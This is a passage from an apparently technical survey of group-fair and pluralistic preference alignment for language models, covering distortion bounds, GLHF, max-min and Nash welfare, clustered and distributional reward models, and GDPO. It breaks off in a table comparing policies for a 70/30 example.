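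Liu and colleagues prove a rate of $O(\log K/K)$ for the second algorithm's expected squared gradient measure, where $K$ is the number of rounds. In their proof, the number of trajectories per estimate grows with the square of the round number, so the total number of trajectories grows roughly as $K^3$. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many rounds and eight times as many trajectories.

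This result needs the *Minty condition*, which requires a point $(\theta^*,\xi^*)$ such that

$$\big\langle\nabla_\theta f_\xi(\lambda_\theta),\,\theta-\theta^*\big\rangle-\big\langle\nabla_\xi f_\xi(\lambda_\theta),\,\xi-\xi^*\big\rangle\ge 0$$

for every $\theta$ and $\xi$. In other words, the combined direction of the two players' updates never points away from one particular solution. Liu and colleagues call the condition standard in this branch of optimisation, but neural networks would normally violate it. Swapping two hidden units gives different parameters for the same policy. With $\xi$ held at $\xi^*$, the condition implies that the cost never falls along a straight line leading away from $\theta^*$. Since the swapped network has the same cost, the cost would have to stay constant all the way between the two. Averaging the weights of two different hidden units usually changes what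 a network computes, so this is unlikely.

The nonconcave case matters for welfare. Suppose each group's estimated average reward could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the cost is minus the sum of logarithms. This cost is convex in the errors, so the first algorithm's theory doesn't apply, but the worst case is easy to find by hand. It occurs when both estimates are 0.1 too high. The true rewards are then 0.7 and 0.1, and the weights become 1.43 and 10. Group 2 gets seven times the weight of group 1, compared with four times before. Uncertainty about the rewards therefore strengthens the preference for the worse-off group, even when the uncertainty is the same for both.

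### The language-model test

Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a dataset of preferences about safety. The aim was to maximise a helpfulness score $R$ while keeping the average score $C$ from a harmfulness model at or below zero. The training objective was

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{0\le\xi\le\xi_{\max}}\;-R(\lambda_\theta)+\xi\,C(\lambda_\theta).$$

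Over five random seeds, this quantity fell steadily and then levelled off. This supports the claim that the algorithm can converge when training a language model, whereas earlier work used small tables of states. It doesn't show that the trained model was more helpful or less harmful, since the paper reports neither score separately. For example, the objective could fall from 4 to 0 even if $R$ dropped from 1 to 0, as long as $C$ went from 1 to 0 and $\xi$ from 5 to 0. The experiment also had no groups of users, so it provides no evidence that the method serves any group better.

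The experiment also tests less of the theory than it appears to. The objective is linear in $\xi$, but the convergence theorem assumes strong concavity. A small quadratic penalty on $\xi$ would satisfy this part of the assumption. The ten steps on $\xi$ in each round all used the same estimate of $C$, so apart from the limits on $\xi$, they amount to one step ten times as large. The paper also reports convergence for the second algorithm, on an exploration task with ten states and five actions.

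### From single responses to conversations

Most of the difficulty disappears when a language model gives only one response to each prompt. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy measure is the prompt frequency times the response probability. A utility that is concave in the occupancy measure is therefore also concave in the response probabilities, and the analysis doesn't need hidden convexity. Optimisation is still difficult because the probabilities come from a neural network, for which none of these theorems guarantees the best policy.

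In a conversation, the state includes everything said so far, and the user's replies determine the next state. An early answer can change what the user asks later, or whether they stay. If users in a badly served group leave after one turn, an average over turns will give them little weight, and the policy may look fairer than it is. The groups also reply differently, so each has its own occupancy measure even under the same policy. The theorems assume the policy observes the full state, but a user's group is usually hidden.

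In a conversation, unlike in a single response, the policy can also ask the user a question. In the A/B example, suppose asking would reveal the user's group but lower every user's reward by 0.1. The policy could then give each user the response they prefer, for a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 from choosing at random. *When to Ask a Question* studies how the best policy for asking changes with the welfare function.

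## Welfare guarantees for every group at once

Minimising the largest group loss, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, doesn't ensure that every group is well served. Once a group's loss is below the maximum, lowering it further doesn't improve the objective, so that group can stay far from its own lowest achievable loss. The loss also measures how well a policy predicts people's choices, not how much they gain from its responses. Welfare objectives measure those gains directly, but this requires knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another, which is hard to infer from comparisons.

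Researchers have recently worked out how much welfare a developer can guarantee using only preference comparisons, and whether that guarantee can hold for every group at once.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the welfare lost by learning from comparisons. It defines *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. The ideal value is 1, and a value of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

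In their model, each person has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses A over B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(A)-u(B)]\big).$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow utilities. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the penalty strength in RLHF and DPO. The earlier 80/20 population fits the model with $\beta=5$. The majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.20 against 0.16, but A wins 58.6% of comparisons. A policy that always gives A has a ratio of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25.

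The ratio can be worse in other populations. Suppose $\beta$ is still 5 and there are many possible responses, one of which is special. Suppose also that 19.9% of people value the special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80.1% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly, so the comparisons don't show which response is special. Its average utility is 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others. A method that can only guess will nearly always miss it, so the best average utility is about 2.5 times what the method achieves.

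Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | $D(\beta)$ | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
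| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

More consistent choices make the problem harder because they reveal less about how strong each preference is. When $\beta$ is large, someone with a mild preference chooses almost as predictably as someone with a strong one. When $\beta$ is small, the chance of choosing a response varies almost linearly with the utility gap, so averaging choices is nearly the same as averaging utilities.

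Asking each person more than one question could show that the same people keep choosing the special response, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response head to head. Most standard voting rules have this property. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences.

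### Why Nash learning reaches the bound

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves exactly $D(\beta)$ with unlimited data. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy always exists if policies can randomise. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy chooses randomly among the three.

The proof relies on one inequality. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

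$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

For gaps between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\beta L$, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope $\beta\ell$. The right-hand side is linear, so averaging it over people gives average utilities. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average utility of the Nash policy and $W^*$ the highest that any allowed policy can achieve. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with that best policy, so

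$$0\le L\,W(\pi)-\ell\,W^*,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{W^*}{W(\pi)}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=D(\beta).$$

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$, or 6.4 at $\beta=5$, if the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, but can be far worse if that distance is limited. Suppose that, at $\beta=5$, 97.5% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 2.5% value only B, at 1. The reference policy almost never writes C, and the limit keeps C rare, so the practical options are A, with an average utility of 0.195, and B, with 0.025. If C appears in the data 400 times as often as A or B, the learned rewards depend mainly on how often each beats C, which is 3.0% of the time for A and 3.1% for B. RLHF therefore prefers B, although A's average utility is nearly 8 times as high. A similar population at $\beta=10$, with even more lopsided data,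 gives a ratio of about 500.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution of compared responses and that of the reference policy. The paper analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores. In a representative regime, the distortion of this method is proportional to $\beta B$ up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Without the mismatch, the distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the worst cases by sampling the compared responses from the reference policy, without switching to Nash learning.

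All these results assume that $\beta$ is the same for everyone, which makes consistent choices a sign of strong preferences. The ratio also depends on where utility is zero, but the bound holds for any zero point that keeps everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. Setting the utility of each person's least favourite response to zero gives the strictest version.

### A policy that sees overlapping groups

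A policy with high average welfare can still leave a minority with nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to every group in a list drawn up in advance. It compares the policy with each group's best *lottery*, a fixed set of probabilities over responses that doesn't depend on who is asking.

The policy must take a user's group memberships as input. Suppose ten separate groups each value a different response and nothing else. If every user faces the same lottery over responses, some group gets its response at most a tenth of the time, so the ratio of that group's best possible welfare to its actual welfare is at least 10. Brodkey and colleagues point out that assistants tied to a user account often have relevant information, such as custom instructions and memory.

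If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning separately on each one. But a user may be a parent, a nurse and over 60, and can receive only one response, even if the policies learned for those three groups would give different ones. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would avoid this conflict, but 20 groups can produce over a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

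Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. It handles one prompt with $m$ candidate responses, and each user makes one comparison:

1. Observe the user's groups and average those groups' lotteries, with each counting in proportion to its weight times its learning rate. This average is the current policy $\pi$ for that user.
2. Draw one response from $\pi$ and another uniformly from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
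3. If $a$ wins and $b$ loses, give $a$ a score of $\pi(b)/(\pi(a)+\pi(b))$, give $b$ a score of $-\pi(a)/(\pi(a)+\pi(b))$, and give every other response zero.
4. For each of the user's groups, raise the weight if the group's lottery has a positive average score, and lower it if the average is negative.
5. Shift each of those lotteries towards responses with high scores. If a lottery has moved too far from the reference policy, bring it back within the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence.

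After the last comparison, GLHF returns the average of the policies from all rounds. This average is easy to serve by picking a past round at random and using its policy.

Suppose a user belongs to two groups with equal weights and learning rates of 0.1. One group's lottery gives A 80% of the time and the other gives it 20% of the time; otherwise they give B. The policy gives A and B equal probability, and the user chooses A, so A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5. The lotteries' average scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the first group's weight rises by 3% and the second's falls by 3%. The probability of A rises to 81.6% in the first lottery and 21.6% in the second.

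The current policy's average score is always zero. If one group's lottery keeps doing better than the policy among the group's members, its weight grows and the policy moves towards it. Each lottery also learns from its group members' choices, so no fixed alternative can keep beating that lottery by much. Together, these effects limit how much any fixed alternative can beat the policy within a group.

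### From comparisons to welfare

Brodkey and colleagues call the largest such advantage the group's *exploitability*: the best alternative lottery's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. After $T$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exploitability for every group $k$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\,p_k}}+\frac{8RH}{T\,p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of the population. $R$ is $m-1$ if the algorithm chooses pairs as in step 2, and $m(m-1)/2$ if it draws them uniformly at random. $H$ adds the allowed divergence from the reference policy to terms that grow with $\log K$, the logarithm of the number of groups, and $\log(1/\delta)$. This part of the theory needs no assumption about utilities.

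Consider an example with four responses, ten groups, an allowed divergence of 0.5 and 95% confidence. Ensuring that no alternative wins more than 55% of comparisons within a group that makes up 10% of the population ($\varepsilon_k=0.1$) takes about 2.1 million comparisons. Increasing the number of groups to 1,000 raises this to about 4.0 million, whereas shrinking the group to 1% of the population raises it to about 22 million. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends much more on the size of the group than on the number of groups. The constants are pessimistic, since GLHF worked well with about 3,000 comparisons in a test with coffee ratings. The theorem covers only a single prompt and a fixed list of responses.

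The argument for Nash learning then applies within each group. If $W_k(\pi)$ is the group's average utility and $W_k^*$ is the utility of its best allowed lottery,

$$W_k(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{W_k^*}{D(\beta)}-\frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}.$$

For $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon_k=0.1$, a group that could have had 0.6 is guaranteed only about 0.20. A small $\beta$ improves the ratio but magnifies the sampling error, because it makes choices nearly random and therefore less informative.

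The guarantee measures each group's welfare relative to that group's own best lottery, so the developer doesn't need to know whether a utility of 0.5 means the same to nurses as to parents. Averaging within a group still requires its members' utilities to be comparable.

No algorithm can guarantee a better ratio in general, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences. In that case, knowing the groups doesn't help, and every group can look like the population with the hidden special response.

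GLHF's guarantee also covers changes in the mix of groups. Suppose a future population is a mixture of the named groups with weights $q_k$, and the members of each group stay the same. The policy's average utility is then $\sum_k q_k W_k(\pi)$, and no fixed lottery can exceed $\sum_k q_k W_k^*$. The same ratio therefore holds for every mixture, apart from sampling error. The set of these mixtures is the ambiguity set of group DRO.

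Populations outside that set may not have the same protection, even if every member belongs to a named group. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, there are three equally common kinds of user, who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first two kinds, and another contains the last two. A policy that gives A only to the second kind has a distortion of 2 for each group but 3 for the population, because two-thirds of all users get B. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the bound to the current population.

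### Groups whose members agree

The ratio $D(\beta)$ allows for any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a better bound for groups whose members want similar things. Let $\text{Res}_k$ be the average utility the members would have if each received their favourite response, minus $W_k^*$. Then

$$W_k(\pi)\;\ge\;W_k^*-\big(D(\beta)-1\big)\,\text{Res}_k-\frac{\varepsilon_k}{2\sigma(\beta)-1}.$$

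Suppose that $\beta=5$, the members' favourites are worth 0.80 on average, and the best lottery is worth 0.75. Ignoring sampling error, the group is guaranteed at least 0.67, so the distortion is at most 1.11, compared with 2.53 under the general bound. If everyone shares a favourite and the policy is allowed to always choose it, the distortion approaches 1. But if the best lottery were worth only 0.5, this bound would guarantee 0.04, less than the 0.20 from the general bound.

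Only differences in utility enter this bound, so the choice of zero point doesn't matter. Narrowing a group can make its guarantee more or less useful, because its members may agree more but its smaller size increases the sampling error. Since groups may overlap and adding more has little downside, a developer can specify both "nurses" and "nurses over 60" and get a guarantee for each.

### Known parties who share a policy

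Sometimes everyone has to share one policy, for example because an institution wants a single standard of behaviour. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* for $M$ known parties, each a person or a group. They consider three welfare functions: the parties' average reward (utilitarian), Nash welfare and the max-min objective, which they call egalitarian. *Leximin* welfare would also break ties by comparing the second-lowest rewards, but their theorem covers only the lowest reward.

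Their example shows why party labels matter. One party values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and an equally large party values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a pooled reward can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward for each party, both the Nash and egalitarian objectives choose B. This choice depends on the theory's restriction to policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, since an even mixture of A and C would also give each party an average of ½.

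Like Mukherjee and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties share a few underlying traits and weight them differently. Their method estimates all the rewards jointly and builds a confidence set for each party. It then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets. For all three welfare functions, the shortfall from the best achievable welfare is at most a constant times

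$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

with $n$ comparisons per party, $d$ features and $r$ shared traits. The factor $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons say little about the responses that the best policy would give.

Sharing traits helps only when there are many parties. With 1,000 features, three traits, 1,000 parties and 95% confidence, the expression in brackets is about 80, compared with roughly 1,000 if each party's reward is fitted separately. With only ten parties, it is over 6,000, so the bound gives no reason to prefer joint fitting.

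This shortfall shrinks to zero with more data, whereas distortion generally does not. The two differ because Zhong and colleagues give each party a single reward function, which repeated comparisons eventually reveal, while Brodkey and colleagues let members of a group have different utilities. If a "party" were the 80/20 population, its fitted reward would rank A first no matter how much data it supplied, and the shortfall theorem would no longer apply.

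Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point by adding a constant to all rewards, as the earlier α-fair method does. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

An absolute minimum reward depends even more directly on the zero point. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise one population's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a chosen floor. The best policy is the usual RLHF policy for the reward $r_1+\lambda r_2$, where $r_2$ is the protected group's reward, so training only has to find the number $\lambda$. Suppose the main population values A at 1 and B at 0, the protected group has the opposite values, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the penalty strength is 0.5. Without a floor, the trained policy answers B 12% of the time. A $\lambda$ of about 0.58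 raises this to 30%, which gives the protected group an average reward of 0.3 and so meets a floor of 0.3.

Latham and Moharrami bound how far the learned policy can violate the floor, and give a cautious version that meets the floor with high probability. They note that comparisons can't be used to determine what a reward of 0.3 means, so the developer needs a calibrated scale. Requiring an improvement over the reference policy removes the need to set a zero point, but a protected group that the reference policy serves badly could then remain badly off. The floor also applies only on average over a fixed distribution of prompts.

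### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Small groups usually supply less data than they need, so a developer may help them more by changing who labels the comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI model's predictions for the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others.

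Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, gives each person a *supervision utility*, $U_i$, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A human label removes the error on one comparison. The method repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho},$$

where $w_i$ is a priority weight and a lower $\rho$ favours people with inaccurate labels. At $\rho=-5$, a small improvement for someone at 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9.

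Ding and colleagues prove that buying labels one at a time maximises this sum exactly. Labels for different people don't affect each other, and each person's most valuable labels come first, so an early purchase never has to be undone. But the errors are estimates from other AI models, and the theorem does not guarantee their accuracy. In tests on synthetic personas from Africa, with human labels for 20% of comparisons and $\rho=-5$, average supervision utility rose from 81.9% to 90.2%. Choosing with full knowledge of the labels would have raised it to 96.7%, so poor estimates prevented nearly half the possible gain.

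The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the mixed labels from four collections of personas. These policies recovered 75–86% of the average improvement in predicting preferences that a full set of true labels would have given. The choice of welfare function mattered much less at this stage. In two collections, switching between four welfare settings changed each measure of performance on the training personas by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points. Selecting informative comparisons therefore seems to matter more than the exact choice of welfare function, at least for these personas.

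### Levels, shortfalls and ratios

| Method | What it promises | Policy | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | A low largest training loss | Sees the group | Known |
| Nash learning | A ratio to the population's best average utility | Same for everyone | Not needed |
| GLHF | A ratio to each group's best lottery | Sees memberships | Known, may overlap |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | A small shortfall from the best collective welfare | Same for everyone | Known |
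| Latham and Moharrami's method | An absolute floor, up to a bounded violation | Same for everyone | Known |
| Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition | The highest estimated welfare from accurate labels | No promise about the policy | Known individuals |

These guarantees can require different policies. In the earlier example, group 1 values only A, at 1, and group 2 values only B, at 0.2. The best shared policy answers A one time in six under the max-min objective and five times in six under worst-case regret. Minimising the largest ratio means answering A half the time, which gives each group half of its maximum value. A policy that can use group membership can be optimal by all three standards.

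## Pluralistic reward models and what worst-case training does with them

A policy can give each group what it wants only if someone knows what the groups prefer and who belongs to them, and most preference datasets record neither. *Pluralistic reward models* try to fill this gap by representing disagreement through several reward functions, a distribution of rewards, or a separate reward for each user. Worst-case training can then treat those rewards as its groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does. But this training produces one compromise, which may keep little of the variety that the reward model represented.

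Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and 70% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. Everyone chooses the answer they value more. Pooled training fits a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, which predicts the vote share correctly. But if the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.98% of the time at the common setting of $\beta=0.1$.

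Some developers discard the disagreement even earlier, by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. In their social-choice survey, Halpern and colleagues note that the learned reward then follows the *Copeland rule* instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A 51/49 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so a reward model trained on those labels cannot learn the difference.

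### Sorting annotators into clusters

To find groups that nobody recorded, Chakraborty and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing who belongs where and refitting the models:

1. Choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all the choices that person made. Assign the person to the cluster whose model gives the highest product.
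3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from its own annotators, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models settle.

This requires an identifier for each annotator and several comparisons from each. Suppose one group chooses A 90% of the time and another chooses A 20% of the time, and the two reward models already predict these rates. With ten comparisons per person, the second step misplaces about 0.2% of the first group and 0.6% of the second. With one comparison per person, it misplaces 10% and 20%, because it can only sort people by the answer they gave. Everyone in the first cluster then chose A, so its reward gap grows without limit at the next refit, and the method mistakes ordinary inconsistency for two groups with extreme preferences.

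Assigning each person wholly to one cluster also ignores uncertainty about which cluster they belong to. If someone chose A six times out of ten, their choices are only about twice as likely under the first model as under the second, but all their comparisons go to the first. Standard expectation-maximisation would split the comparisons between the models in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to each cluster.

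Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, split evenly into two groups with different instructions. After four rounds, it had assigned every annotator to the correct group. This was an easy case, because the researchers knew there were two groups and had given each a distinct preference.

### Prototypes and mixed membership

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, let people belong partly to several groups. They start from the *ideal point model*, an idea from psychology in which each person has a favourite point in some space and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. Person $i$'s ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes $p_k$:

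$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik}=1.$$

The chance that this person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$h\big(\|f(x,y_2)-f(a_i)\|^2-\|f(x,y_1)-f(a_i)\|^2\big),$$

where $f$ is a small learned network and $h$ is an increasing function that equals ½ at zero. At each training step, the method draws a batch of comparisons, computes the ideal points of the people who made them, measures the distances to the two responses, and updates the network, the prototypes and the weights together. For a new user, it freezes everything except that person's weights, so a few comparisons can be enough.

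In a second version, each prototype is a function of the prompt, and a response's score is an inner product with the person's average of those functions. Apart from any rescaling of the vectors, each person's reward is then the same weighted average of $K$ prototype rewards. This has a useful consequence for worst-case training. If $R_k(\pi)$ is the expected reward of prototype $k$ under policy $\pi$, then person $i$ receives

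$$\sum_k w_{ik}R_k(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_k R_k(\pi).$$

Maximising the lowest prototype reward therefore sets a floor on the reward for everyone whose preferences mix the prototypes, including people who fit no single group. This floor can be needlessly low, for example when everyone is an even mixture of two opposed prototypes, because the max-min policy then protects two extreme positions that nobody holds.

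When Chen and colleagues simulated users with between two and six different interests, accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough comparisons from each user. In another simulation, adding prototypes lowered accuracy when each user supplied few comparisons. A developer with sparse data may therefore do better with fewer prototypes than interests.

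### Distributions of reward

Distributional preference learning, developed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of tracking individuals. The spread shows where something missing from the data affects people's judgements. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the conflict without labels showing which comparisons came from which task. Scoring responses cautiously then made the model much less likely to favour responses produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

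The simplest version gives response $y$ a normal distribution with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. If the two utilities are independent, the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Training minimises the usual average surprise at people's choices. The trouble is that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine how large the disagreement is in absolute terms.

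Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale by also asking whether each response is better than two fixed standards, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances of passing them, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, with standards at −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 90% of the time and the upper one 30% has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 1.11. Training adds the loss on these *anchor* labels to the loss on comparisons. The anchors also fix the zero point, which is required for max-min objectives and which comparisons cannot determine.

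In the experiments, however, the anchors contained little information about people. An existing reward model or a language model gave each response one score, and the researchers checked whether that score passed two cut-offs. A single score can't show how much users disagree about a response, but it does carry information about quality, so better results may not come from better estimates of disagreement. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 73.2% to 80.4%. On the PPE-P test, they raised accuracy only from 57.7% to 58.2%, which is below the 59.3% scored by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

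When a reward model predicts both a mean $r$ and a spread $s$ for each response, the developer can rank responses by a low quantile, such as $r-1.28\,s$ for the tenth percentile. Fang and colleagues found that lower quantiles selected better responses, as judged by another reward model. On contested questions, this rule also favours compromise. In the 70/30 example, A has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so its tenth percentile is about 0.11. A balanced response worth 0.6 to everyone would rank above A despite its lower mean. Without such a response, the rule always selects A, whereas a max-min policy would choose A and B equally often.

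*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on the strength of preferences instead. It treats $\beta$ in the DPO loss as a random quantity, learns its distribution alongside the policy, and averages the predicted choice probability over it. This method needs no group labels and lets some people choose more decisively than others. But $\beta$ is always positive, so everyone in the model leans towards the same response, and the 30% who want B can be represented only as people who often choose wrongly.

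### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want each viewpoint to be a complete reward function, but without identifying annotators. They fit an ensemble of reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one. For each pair of responses, every member votes for the one it scores higher. The ensemble is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if the weighted vote matches the annotators' vote $p^*$ with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$:

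$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]-p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but a small ensemble can be a good approximation. The vote share among $k$ randomly chosen annotators has a variance of at most $1/(4k)$, so some ensemble of 25 members has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most ten percentage points. This proves that such an ensemble exists but does not provide a way to find it.

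In practice, the researchers add reward models to the ensemble one at a time. In the 70/30 example, the first reward model learns that A is more popular and ranks A above B, so the ensemble predicts 100% instead of 70%. The second trains on the remaining error of −0.3, so it ranks B above A. Refitting the weights then gives 0.7 and 0.3, which matches the 70/30 split.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four members had lower error than any single reward function that always gives its full vote to one side. This baseline is weak, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70% vote share without an ensemble. The ensemble's real advantage is that each member represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train a separate policy. The method needs several annotators per comparison.

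Pooled votes also can't reveal which people disagree across questions. Suppose a second question has answers C and D, and C also wins 70% of the vote. Two quite different populations fit:

- 70% want A and C, and 30% want B and D.
- 40% want A and C, 30% want A and D, and 30% want B and C.

An ensemble that copies either population is perfectly calibrated, but worst-case training treats the two ensembles differently. If the two questions are equally common, a policy that always gives A and C gives the first population's minority neither of the answers it prefers. In the second population, the same policy gives everyone at least one of the two answers they prefer, and no policy has a better worst case. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true groups from such data. A max-min policy trained on a calibrated ensemble may therefore protect groups that don't exist while overlooking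 a real group that never gets an answer it prefers.

Their treatment of extreme members can also conflict with a max-min objective. They score each member by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that removing members with very high scores need not harm calibration much. Suppose that 5% of people disagree with the other 95% on every comparison. The majority's reward then scores 5% and the minority's scores 95%, so the theorem's definition can class the minority as an outlier. Removing it adds a mean squared error of only 0.0025, but it also removes the group that a max-min objective would protect. Removal is sensible if the 5% want dangerous instructions but not if they speak a minority dialect, and the score is the same in both cases.

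### Beliefs first, responses second

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, build the distribution into the policy itself. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model state a *belief* $b$, such as "somewhat good" or "very bad", and then write a response that expresses it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid b,x).$$

Training uses two losses. A calibration loss moves the model's probabilities for the beliefs towards a target distribution. A DPO loss, with the belief added to the prompt, then trains the model to prefer responses that match that belief. Because each comparison now includes the belief behind it, people with different preferences no longer supply contradictory comparisons for the same prompt.

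The experiment used shares of opinion from real surveys in three countries and responses written by GPT-3.5. The metric was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the survey, which is zero for a perfect match. For the United States, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a distance of 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. GDPO's lead is unsurprising, since it trains directly on the target shares. The DPO result is more informative. DPO moved the model further from the population than fine-tuning alone, which fits the calculation for small $\beta$ above.

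Yao and colleagues contrast their aim with that of robust methods such as Dr. DPO, which treat conflicting comparisons as noise that training should withstand. The two approaches can overlap, depending on the target distribution, which developers may either calculate from counts in the data or set by hand for fairness. Setting it to 50/50 in the example would make GDPO behave like a max-min policy. GDPO needs explicit beliefs, which most preference datasets lack, and a separate model for each group.

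### Three senses of pluralism

People who call a model pluralistic may mean different things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or in one response that brings them together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
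- **Steerable pluralism.** When someone specifies a viewpoint, value or group, the response faithfully reflects it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of this.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The table compares four policies for the 70/30 question, ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

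| Policy | How often it answers A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | Always | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
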